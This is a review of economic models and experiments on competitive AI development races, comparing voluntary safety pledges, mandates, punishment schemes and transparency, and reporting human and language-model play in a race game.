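*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers could slow down unsafe rivals by reporting their misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with them. Punishing a rival takes effort, so it also slows the punisher.

In the commitment paper's example of efficient punishment, the punishment cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher now finishes first, after about 142 rounds, with an average payoff of roughly 72 a round, while the offender gets less than 2.

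At a disaster risk of 60%, punishment is an improvement because developers who switch to safe work earn 51 each instead of 30.8. At 20%, punishment still makes unsafe work unprofitable, but it does harm because two safe developers earn 51 each, while two unsafe ones would have earned 61.6 each without it. This over-regulation result holds across a large part of the low-risk zone.

Weaker punishment causes the opposite problem, leaving unsafe work common in much of the dilemma zone. If punishing slows both the punisher and the offender by 1, the punisher stops while the offender still advances at 0.5. An outside institution can punish offenders without slowing other developers, but it faces a similar trade-off. Cutting an offender's speed by 0.5 instead of 1 reduces over-regulation but also prevents less unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

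Han and colleagues modelled rewards by letting safe developers speed each other up. These rewards never suppressed worthwhile risk-taking, including at low risk, though in the dilemma zone punishment usually worked at least as well. The researchers recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

The over-regulation result depends heavily on how the model counts benefits. It averages earnings per round, so a developer that reaches the prize in two-thirds of the time gets 50% more from it per round. If earnings were totaled over the whole race instead, two safe developers would earn 5,100 each, two unsafe developers facing a 20% risk would expect only about 4,100 each, and the low-risk zone would almost vanish.

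The payoffs also exclude harm to anyone but the developers. At a 20% risk, unsafe work would stop being worthwhile if the payoffs counted a harm to outsiders of about 3,500 per disaster, roughly a third of the prize. Someone worried about catastrophic accidents would be unlikely to call a rule against such work over-regulation.

### Adding the pledge

The commitment stage comes before the race. Neither developer has a special role as proposer. Each is either willing or unwilling to promise safe work in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both are willing. A developer that refuses may work unsafely without penalty. One that signs and then works unsafely faces punishment, either from its partner or from an institution. The model includes five strategies:

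| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Works safely and punishes a breach | Works unsafely |
| Lenient signer | Yes | Works safely but never punishes | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Works unsafely |
| Safe non-signer | No | Does not arise | Works safely |

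When an institution does the punishing, the first strategy drops out.

When punishment is efficient and signing is free, the two levels of risk lead to different outcomes. At 60%, two punishing signers earn 51 each. An open risk-taker earns 30.8 whether it meets a signer or another risk-taker, because signers also work unsafely when there is no agreement. A cheat that meets a punishing signer earns less than 2. Developers who copy more successful strategies therefore move towards signing and keeping their word. At 20%, two punishing signers still earn 51 each, but an open risk-taker earns 61.6 against everyone except a safe non-signer, against which it earns even more. Developers therefore stop signing, and nobody punishes them for it. The same pledge thus encourages safety at the higher risk and permits speed at the lower one, without a regulator having to measure the risk.

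The pledge works only if it is conditional, with signers ready to race against anyone who refuses it. If a punishing signer developed safely even against a refuser, the refuser would earn 61 at a 60% risk and the signer would earn 0.6.

Much of the pledge's value comes from showing a developer, before the race starts, that its opponent has refused to sign. Han and colleagues (2019) included developers that start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. This strategy did not sustain safety in a short race, because an unsafe opponent gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead and takes the whole prize. At a 60% risk, the copying developer earns about 2 a round against such an opponent, compared with 30.8 for a signer that learns of the refusal before the start.

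The simulation results match this reasoning. Open risk-takers dominate at low risk, signers who punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers dominate at higher risks. As long as punishment is available, safe work prevails at risks of 75% and 90% with or without pledges, so pledges make the most difference at lower risks. Institutional punishment gives similar results. The pattern also holds when imitation is ten times weaker or stronger.

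If punishment is inefficient, however, some cheats persist. Lenient signers add to the problem because they benefit when others punish cheats but don't punish cheats themselves. When everyone keeps the agreement, lenient signers earn as much as punishing signers, so they can become common by chance, and cheats can then spread.

### What the result depends on

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* acknowledges that its pledges are "akin more closely to actual law-enforced regulation" than to soft law, meaning standards that governments do not directly enforce. It suggests using legal contracts and having an institution, probably an international one, support the sanctions. The paper therefore compares two enforced systems, one of which developers may decline to join. This comparison provides little support for the unenforced pledges that AI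 developers usually make.

The model also assumes quick detection, with punishment beginning in the round after a breach. If a cheat instead hid its unsafe work for 37 rounds, it would complete 55.5 steps while its partner completed 37. Punishment would then slow the cheat to 0.5 steps per round and its partner to 0.7, but the cheat would still finish about a round earlier. Efficient punishment therefore fails if a developer can conceal a breach for a little over half the length of an unpunished unsafe race.

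Someone must also be willing to enforce the agreement. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as players with their own costs. Monitoring costs money and punishing costs more, but a regulator's funding depends only on whether users adopt AI, so in the basic model a regulator always does better by not enforcing, however severe the penalty for developers. Rewarding regulators for catching offenders helps if the technology is not too risky for users. Enforcement also becomes worthwhile if users refuse AI overseen by a regulator with a bad record, as long as enforcing is not too expensive. The problem of getting regulators to enforce applies equally to mandates and to pledges that an institution polices.

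The compulsory rule in the comparison punishes unsafe work at every level of risk. A law that applied only above a certain level could avoid much of the over-regulation. Han and his colleagues reply that regulators would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, which is difficult with a new technology. But the pledge system also needs developers to learn about the risk. In the model, they learn by copying whoever earns the most on average, with disasters included in the average. Real developers facing a rare catastrophe might see only competitors that had cut corners and not yet had a disaster.

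A race may be the wrong description of the industry. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of related research, notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all competition, although several advanced AI systems could succeed side by side. If the prize for finishing first were smaller, developers would be less tempted to neglect safety, and there would be less need for punishment. The models' fixed strategies are another simplification, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also reacted to their position in the race.

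The developers in this model have no hidden types. They all face the same payoffs and copy whatever succeeds, so signing cannot show that one cares more about safety than another. Han and his co-authors say that the commitment stage clarifies intentions, which is true in the narrow sense that refusing to sign reveals that a developer has not agreed to work safely. But some developers sign and then cheat, and when risk is high, the most common kind of safe developer is one that doesn't sign. The pledges work mainly by organising cooperation, and would do so even if every developer cared only about its earnings.

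### Standards, delays and promised release dates

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) compares pledges with two kinds of mandate and ranks a well-chosen mandate first. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

Its two firms choose when to release a model, not how safely to develop it. Quality improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm to the public. In the numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. Each firm therefore wants to release just before the other, and this pushes the date forward until leading is worth no more than following. Qi reports the following results, with time in arbitrary units and social welfare counting both consumers' benefits and public harm:

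| Policy | Release time | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory wait of about 0.19 after announcement | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Binding pledges | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

A minimum standard works because it applies directly to safety. A firm cannot meet it by moving faster than its rival, and if regulators set it correctly, both firms release at the socially best time. Qi concedes that a standard nobody can define precisely may end up working as a delay.

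A compulsory wait regulates timing instead. Qi assumes that development stops when a firm announces that its model is ready, because the regulator must review a fixed version. Firms then supposedly announce earlier to keep their release date at 0.38, which halves development time and lowers the released model's quality from about 32% of its maximum to 17%.

Qi's equations do not support that last step. The wait delays income equally for the first and second firms to announce, so it cancels out when a firm compares the two positions. Under the preprint's own condition, firms would still announce at 0.38 and release the same model about 0.19 later. The delay would leave quality unchanged rather than reduce it. Qi also accepts that a delay would raise quality if firms could keep improving their models during the wait. The preprint gives reason to ask what happens during a waiting period, but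 it is weak evidence that waiting periods backfire.

Qi's result for pledges, like Han's, depends on enforcement. If pledges are not binding, the firms ignore them and release at 0.38. Qi models a credible pledge as one that makes early release impossible, and under that assumption pledges stop the firms from rushing one another and do almost as well as the best standard. They fall slightly short because the firms promise the date that maximises their own profits, without counting harm to the public. If that harm weighed ten times as much, the best release time would be about 3.3, but the firms would still choose 2.4.

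*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience while the rival takes the risk. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Firms that are already holding back give up little by promising to wait, so a rival should infer little from the promise.

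## Models of how rivals respond to a credible promise

Han's and Qi's models relied on someone to enforce developers' promises. In other models, rivals already believe a developer's promise to slow down. Depending on the assumptions, they slow down too, carry on almost as before, or speed up to take the leader's place.

### Why rivals might slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should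 slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off.

A simplified example, separate from the paper's own equations, shows how this can happen. Two developers each divide their resources between speed and safety. A developer's chance of finishing first equals its share of their combined speed. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the fraction of its resources it put into speed. Winning safely is worth 100, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If each developer responds as well as it can to the other's choice, both put a third of their resources into speed. The table shows what happens if one commits to putting less into speed.

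| Commitment | First developer's speed | Rival's speed | First developer's expected gain | Rival's expected gain | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| Small promise by one | 28% | 32% | 33.7 | 36.3 | 30% |
| Large promise by one | 20% | 29% | 32.7 | 42.0 | 25% |
| Common rule for both | 20% | 20% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20% |

The rival slows because it is now more likely to win at any given speed. Extra speed adds less to its chances, and a catastrophe would deprive it of a prize it is now more likely to win. But the rival slows by much less than the developer that made the promise, and it gets most of the benefit. A small promise still leaves that developer slightly better off, but a large one leaves it worse off than no promise would. Both developers would gain if a rule imposed the same large limit on both.

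Companies have a selfish reason to want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that calls for such rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since shared limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A rival therefore cannot conclude from a developer's call for regulation that the developer would slow down alone.

A developer's continued racing does not show that it is indifferent to the danger. In the model, once the number of developers passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race. If it stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so it expects to lose 60. If it joins, its haste raises the chance to 35% and the expected loss to 70, but it also gains a 25% chance of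 a prize worth 100, so overall it expects to lose 45. It therefore joins, even though it would have preferred that nobody race.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. If every developer in such a market promised to use fewer AI chips, AGI could therefore arrive later but be more dangerous when it did.

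The working paper claims only that commitment devices help in some environments, which is a weaker claim than the one in the university's account. The example above also favours commitment devices, because it has only two developers and the loser gets nothing.

### How much one developer can achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three AI developers and finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down achieves little unless it binds all of them. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, spends another 5% on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so developers have more of it at each level of capability if the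 race is slower. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the prospects of all three.

Gan asks how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risks. A hazard of 1% a month for a year, for instance, adds up to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The racing developer's hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

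Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, set at 0.25%. π is the share of the developers' total potential gains that comes from the prize for commercial leadership, set at one half. κ measures how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning that prize. At the fitted value of 7.5% a month, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

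With three developers, the hurdle for accepting a delay is about 8.3% a month. Waiting for income accounts for 0.25 points, and another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds for everyone. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize. An industry that set one pace for all its members would accept a delay that removed just 0.25% a month, because slowing everyone equally doesn't change the odds of winning.

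Without restraint, all three developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the race lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under the best common rule, capability research falls to 0.06% of computing power and the race takes 69 months. The next table shows the results of that rule and two milder ones when all three developers adopt the limit and when only one does.

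| Limit on research | Rivals' research if one developer adopts it | Risk if one adopts it | Risk if all adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In this model, most of the 18-percentage-point drop in risk, to 57%, comes from the pledging developer becoming safer itself. If its two rivals had ignored the pledge and stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%, because the pledging developer would have almost stopped adding its third of the hazard. The rivals' reactions therefore account for only about 4 of the 18 points.

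The reaction is weak because two effects nearly cancel out. When one of three evenly matched developers drops back, the other two each have close to an even chance of the prize, and this encourages speed because a month's head start matters most when the contest is close. But they also have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. Rivals slow down on balance if the prize is large compared with the value that each company would keep without it. For a small pledge, the ratio of the prize to that value must exceed N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan's main example has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals ignore a small pledge and slow down only after a large one. If a fourth developer joined and the ratio stayed at 3, a small pledge would give rivals a reason to speed up.

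This helps explain the difference from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The two papers also treat the resources freed by slowing down differently. In theirs, speed and safety compete for the same resources, so a slower firm also invests more in safety. In Gan's, the restrained developer gives the freed computing power to customers, and its pledge only gains time. The papers also differ on whether the promise would last. One examines what follows if a commitment is credible, while the other notes that a developer at the coordinated pace would gain by speeding up again. They agree on the direction of the response in Gan's main example, where a large pledge slows rivals.

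A pledge to do more safety work raises a different problem, because developers may respond by speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, when all three developers must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, but the same safety effort would reduce it to 4% under a common limit on speed. Making safety research 25% more productive also leads developers to speed up, so the risk falls to 66% instead of the 63% it would reach at their old pace.

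The size of these effects depends on inputs that Gan calls illustrative. The 18-month race and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. If the risk of an unrestrained race is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed pace. The finding that one developer achieves much less than three is more plausible than the exact fraction, but it also assumes that each developer sets its pace once, whereas a real rival could watch the others and adjust.

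### When caution invites exploitation

In some models of the race, rivals have no reason to respond to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as a winner-takes-all contest in which a catastrophe would hurt both sides, and argues that this shared danger cancels out of their decisions. Suppose leading is worth 100, following is worth 20, and each side expects to lose 50 from a possible catastrophe whether it leads or follows. Leading is still better by 80, so each side tries to get ahead, and a promise of restraint by one only makes it easier for the other to lead.

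The subtraction works only if a developer's choice leaves the danger unchanged. If holding back cut the developer's expected loss from 50 to 10, following would be worth 10 and leading 50, so the advantage of leading would fall by half, to 40. How much developers should respond to one another's restraint therefore depends on how much each can change the shared risk by slowing down.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does. One of its objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A country or company that counts only the advantage of moving first overlooks the risk of provoking a competitor to speed up. This objection is weaker when the rival has already decided to race at full speed regardless.

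The same promise about releasing a finished AI model could have opposite effects. In an economic model by Choi and colleagues, firms may rush to be first or wait to learn from a rival's release, and those that wait can keep testing. When testing reveals more than a rival's release would, one firm's early release makes the other more eager to release. What the economists call a fear of missing out may then lead both to rush, even though both waiting could also have been stable. A credible promise to wait would remove that fear.

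When testing is poor and the two models are alike, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from the result. If one firm promises to wait, its rival can no longer learn this way. The rival may then decide that it has to release its own model to find out, and do so earlier than it would have without the promise.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time, so one can slow down first and the other can respond. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the models it has already built remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

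Profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. The behaviour that the economists call the pacing profile works as follows:

- A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses how far above the threshold to go, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In some positions it never stops.
- Firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g, which is free of risk.
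- Firms that are level and slightly above the threshold pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

Suppose g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1. A firm that races instead of keeping to the safe pace develops faster by one half. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time, since some of the gain from its own progress is lost to its rival's. If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up a full 1.0. Slowing down together is therefore half as expensive as slowing down alone. Both patterns are stable when the hazard of racing, λ, lies between these two costs:

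(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α

With these numbers, even joint restraint is not worthwhile if the hazard is below 0.5, and permanent pacing from a level start is not stable. Above 1.0, a leader would hold back for a while even if its rival never did, so constant racing is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1.0, each firm's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

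Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If both race, the leader's future profits are worth 0.345 times its current profit rate. If the leader slows down to let the rival catch up and the rival then keeps racing, that value falls to 0.340. The same equations give 0.370 if the rival catches up and then keeps to the safe pace. Slowing down therefore loses the leader about 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and gains it about 7% if the rival reciprocates, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than roughly 17% likely to reciprocate.

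A signal could have a large effect here because it would need to raise the leader's confidence only a little, but it would be only partly credible. A firm that expects its rival to keep to the safe pace does best by doing the same, as long as the rival would quickly notice a breach, so it has a reason to keep its promise. But a firm that has already decided to race also benefits when its rival slows down, so it would make the same promise, and the rival could not tell from the promise alone which kind of firm it faced.

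This model does not assume that one firm is naturally more careful than the other. A promise helps by giving both firms the same expectation, which a regulator could also do by announcing a common pace. The penalty for a breach can be that both firms race, so no court is needed to enforce the arrangement.

In one model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because firms share a threshold for safe speed that rises as safety improves, so those that keep to it give up less growth. Gan finds that developers instead speed up when safety research improves, because each weighs speed against a danger that has become smaller. Improving safety research would do more for restraint if developers had also agreed on a pace tied to it.

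### Information about intentions and about progress

The leader in that case could see its rival's capability but was unsure of the rival's plans. A developer may instead know that a rival would like to slow down but not whether it has. In January 2026, for example, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower race if others joined them. Rivals who believed them would still want to see inside the two companies to check whether they had slowed down.

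Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, treat these as separate problems, which they call trust and transparency. In their model, each firm develops at full speed until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit even without any promises. At that limit, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. Competition still pushes the technology further. With one set of the paper's parameter values, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9 units of development, while two firms at equal stages of development could go as far as 3.5.

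If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped development, both may continue indefinitely. The first to stop would earn less as its rival pulled ahead, and would still be exposed to the danger from the rival's work. A promise to stop does not solve this, because the firm would still face both problems until its rival could confirm the stop.

The economists then add doubt about intentions by supposing that the rival might be a type that never stops. The result depends on how likely each firm considers this:

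- When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable.
- When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop seldom race forever. If the odds that a rival is willing double, the chance of an endless race falls to roughly a quarter.

A believable pledge could move rivals to the next level of trust, but only if a firm that would never stop would refuse to sign it. This is the separating condition from signalling theory. Better monitoring cannot always replace such a pledge. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm then does better by waiting for proof that the other has stopped than by stopping first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

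*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how long a rival's response can be delayed before restraint breaks down, when firms trust each other but keep new models secret until release. With the earlier values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, restraint is stable for delays of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a longer delay, a firm that raced in secret would be earning profits at a rate at least 84% above that of the safe pace by the time its rival's response reached the market. If the hazard is high enough, restraint is stable however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside developers could shorten the delay.

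### When knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman took a much less favourable view of information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely, depending on how hostile the teams are.

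Suppose there are two teams, each places no value on the other's winning, and everyone's skill is public. If the leader is ahead by 0.8, it can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still beat a rival that has abandoned safety altogether, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.1, it can choose a safety level of just 0.1, and the risk is 90%. The risk is therefore higher when the leader learns that its rival is close behind than when it learns that the rival is far behind.

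The average effect depends on how widely skill varies and how hostile the teams are. Working through the two-team model, with every skill level in the range equally likely, gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill from 0 to 2, rival's win worth nothing | Skill from 0 to 1, rival's win worth half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 42% |

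The first case fits the paper's general conclusion that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The second case is an exception. Learning its own skill makes a team more reckless, but also learning its rival's skill lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because the teams are often far enough apart in skill that the leader can be more careful.

*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper published in 2024 as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, starts from the same trade-off between performance, which helps a developer win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that when capabilities are revealed, competitors have less reason to take risks if they discover a wide gap and more if they discover they are close. Publishing test scores might therefore calm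 the race if the scores showed that the leading developer was far ahead, but could intensify it if they showed a narrow lead.

These results seem to contradict the case for transparency in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because developers can use information differently in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to reward restraint and respond to a breach. Capability information is more likely to be harmful when developers have no shared understanding about pace and are about to make a decision they cannot easily reverse. If they do have such an understanding, an evaluator might report whether each developer is keeping to it without revealing how close their capabilities are. This could provide much of the benefit of transparency at less risk.

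### The models compared

| Model | What is hidden | What a promise changes | Do rivals slow? | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing about the commitment, which rivals believe | How hard rivals must race to have a chance of winning | Yes, though commitments help only in some environments | Speed and safety compete for the same resources |
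| Gan | Nothing | One developer's pace and rivals' odds of the prize | A little after a large pledge; after a small one they may speed up | The size of the prize and the number of developers |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Not central to the argument | Very little | No | Shared danger cancels out of each side's choice |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the models are safe | Whether a rival expects to be beaten to market | Yes if it fears missing out; perhaps not if it was waiting to learn | How much testing reveals compared with a rival's release |
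| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Nothing at first; unreleased models in a later version | Which of two stable patterns the firms expect | Yes at intermediate risk, if they expect restraint in return | Firms can see and answer each other's moves |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped, and whether it ever would | Trust, if a firm that never stops would not sign | Often when trust is high; never when it is low | How quickly news of a stop arrives |
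| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Skill levels, in some versions | Not modelled; disclosure changes how close the race appears | More cautious if the gap is wide, less if it is narrow | Teams choose their safety level once |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Rivals' capabilities, in some versions | Not the focus; disclosure changes how close the race appears | More cautious if the gap is wide, less if it is narrow | How far apart the competitors turn out to be |

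## Laboratory experiments on races and promises

The models differ on whether a competitor slows down when it sees another slow down. Researchers can observe that response in experiments, although the players are volunteers competing for a few pounds or euros. Players cannot make promises in the available experiments on AI races, so the evidence on promises comes from other games, several designed with climate agreements in mind.

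### How people play an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han turned Han's race model into an online game for pairs of strangers. Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves the company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points each round. Players get 1 point each if both play Safe and 2 each if both play Unsafe, but if only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

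A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, but the loser faces no such risk. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner that played Unsafe in three of nine rounds under the 60% maximum faces a 20% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected more safe play under the 90% maximum than under the 60%, and expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% maximum and 56.4% under the 90% maximum.

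The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Two players who stay safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each. A player who makes a single unsafe move against a safe rival wins the whole prize and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player's expected earnings are about 103 points when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, so the temptation to make one unsafe move is almost the same in both cases.

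Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. However, its sessions took place later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices between the two versions was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for players' backgrounds and risk preferences.

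### Conduct as a signal

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The lower estimate comes from a regression that includes the player's opening move (coefficient of 0.607), and the higher one from a regression that omits it (0.640). If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's safe move, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 65%.

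Players who fell behind also tended to play Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely statistically significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players inclined to choose Unsafe also get ahead by doing so, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

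If players really do respond to a rival's moves, conduct can influence a competitor without any promise. Players in the game saw each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. A developer's visible pause might likewise matter more to rivals than a statement about pausing, although companies see one another's work much less clearly. Players need not judge a rival's intentions to respond. A player may copy an unsafe move because it thinks the rival is reckless, to retaliate, or to avoid losing ground.

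These findings are weak evidence, since a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance. The result also depends on the statistical model. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, and the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. The researchers warn against treating the estimates as causal. A stronger experiment would have a computer choose the rival's moves at random.

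### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared their moves with the human data. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which feature of the game best predicted its later unsafe moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
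|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the predictive weight, compared with 48% for people. The models also played much more uniformly than people did. People's opening rounds included all eleven common patterns the researchers identified, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into just two. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their play, but describing a company's executive as bold instead of cautious in the prompt raised a model's unsafe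 play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A model can make a plausible sequence of moves without following the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues report this check only for that model, so it is unclear how well the seven models in the table followed the game.

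The results do not show how AI companies would behave. Executives, staff and investors with a great deal to lose shape a company's choices, and one added sentence would not normally reverse its safety policy. The game also leaves out communication and regulation, so the results do not show how language models would respond to pledges or mandates, let alone how their developers would.

### Whether pledges change contributions

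Evidence on pledges comes from public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to give to a fund that benefits everyone. Unlike races, these games have no prize for finishing first, but they pose the same kind of dilemma because each player does best by keeping their money, even though the group does better if everyone gives.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Each contributed chip returned €0.05 to every member. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points. Beyond that threshold, contributing a €1 chip brought each member an expected €0.45, so the group gained €2.25 but the giver lost €0.55.

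Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a contribution. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Players made their actual contributions in two stages, and after each stage they could see what everyone had contributed. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades had no effect on earnings.

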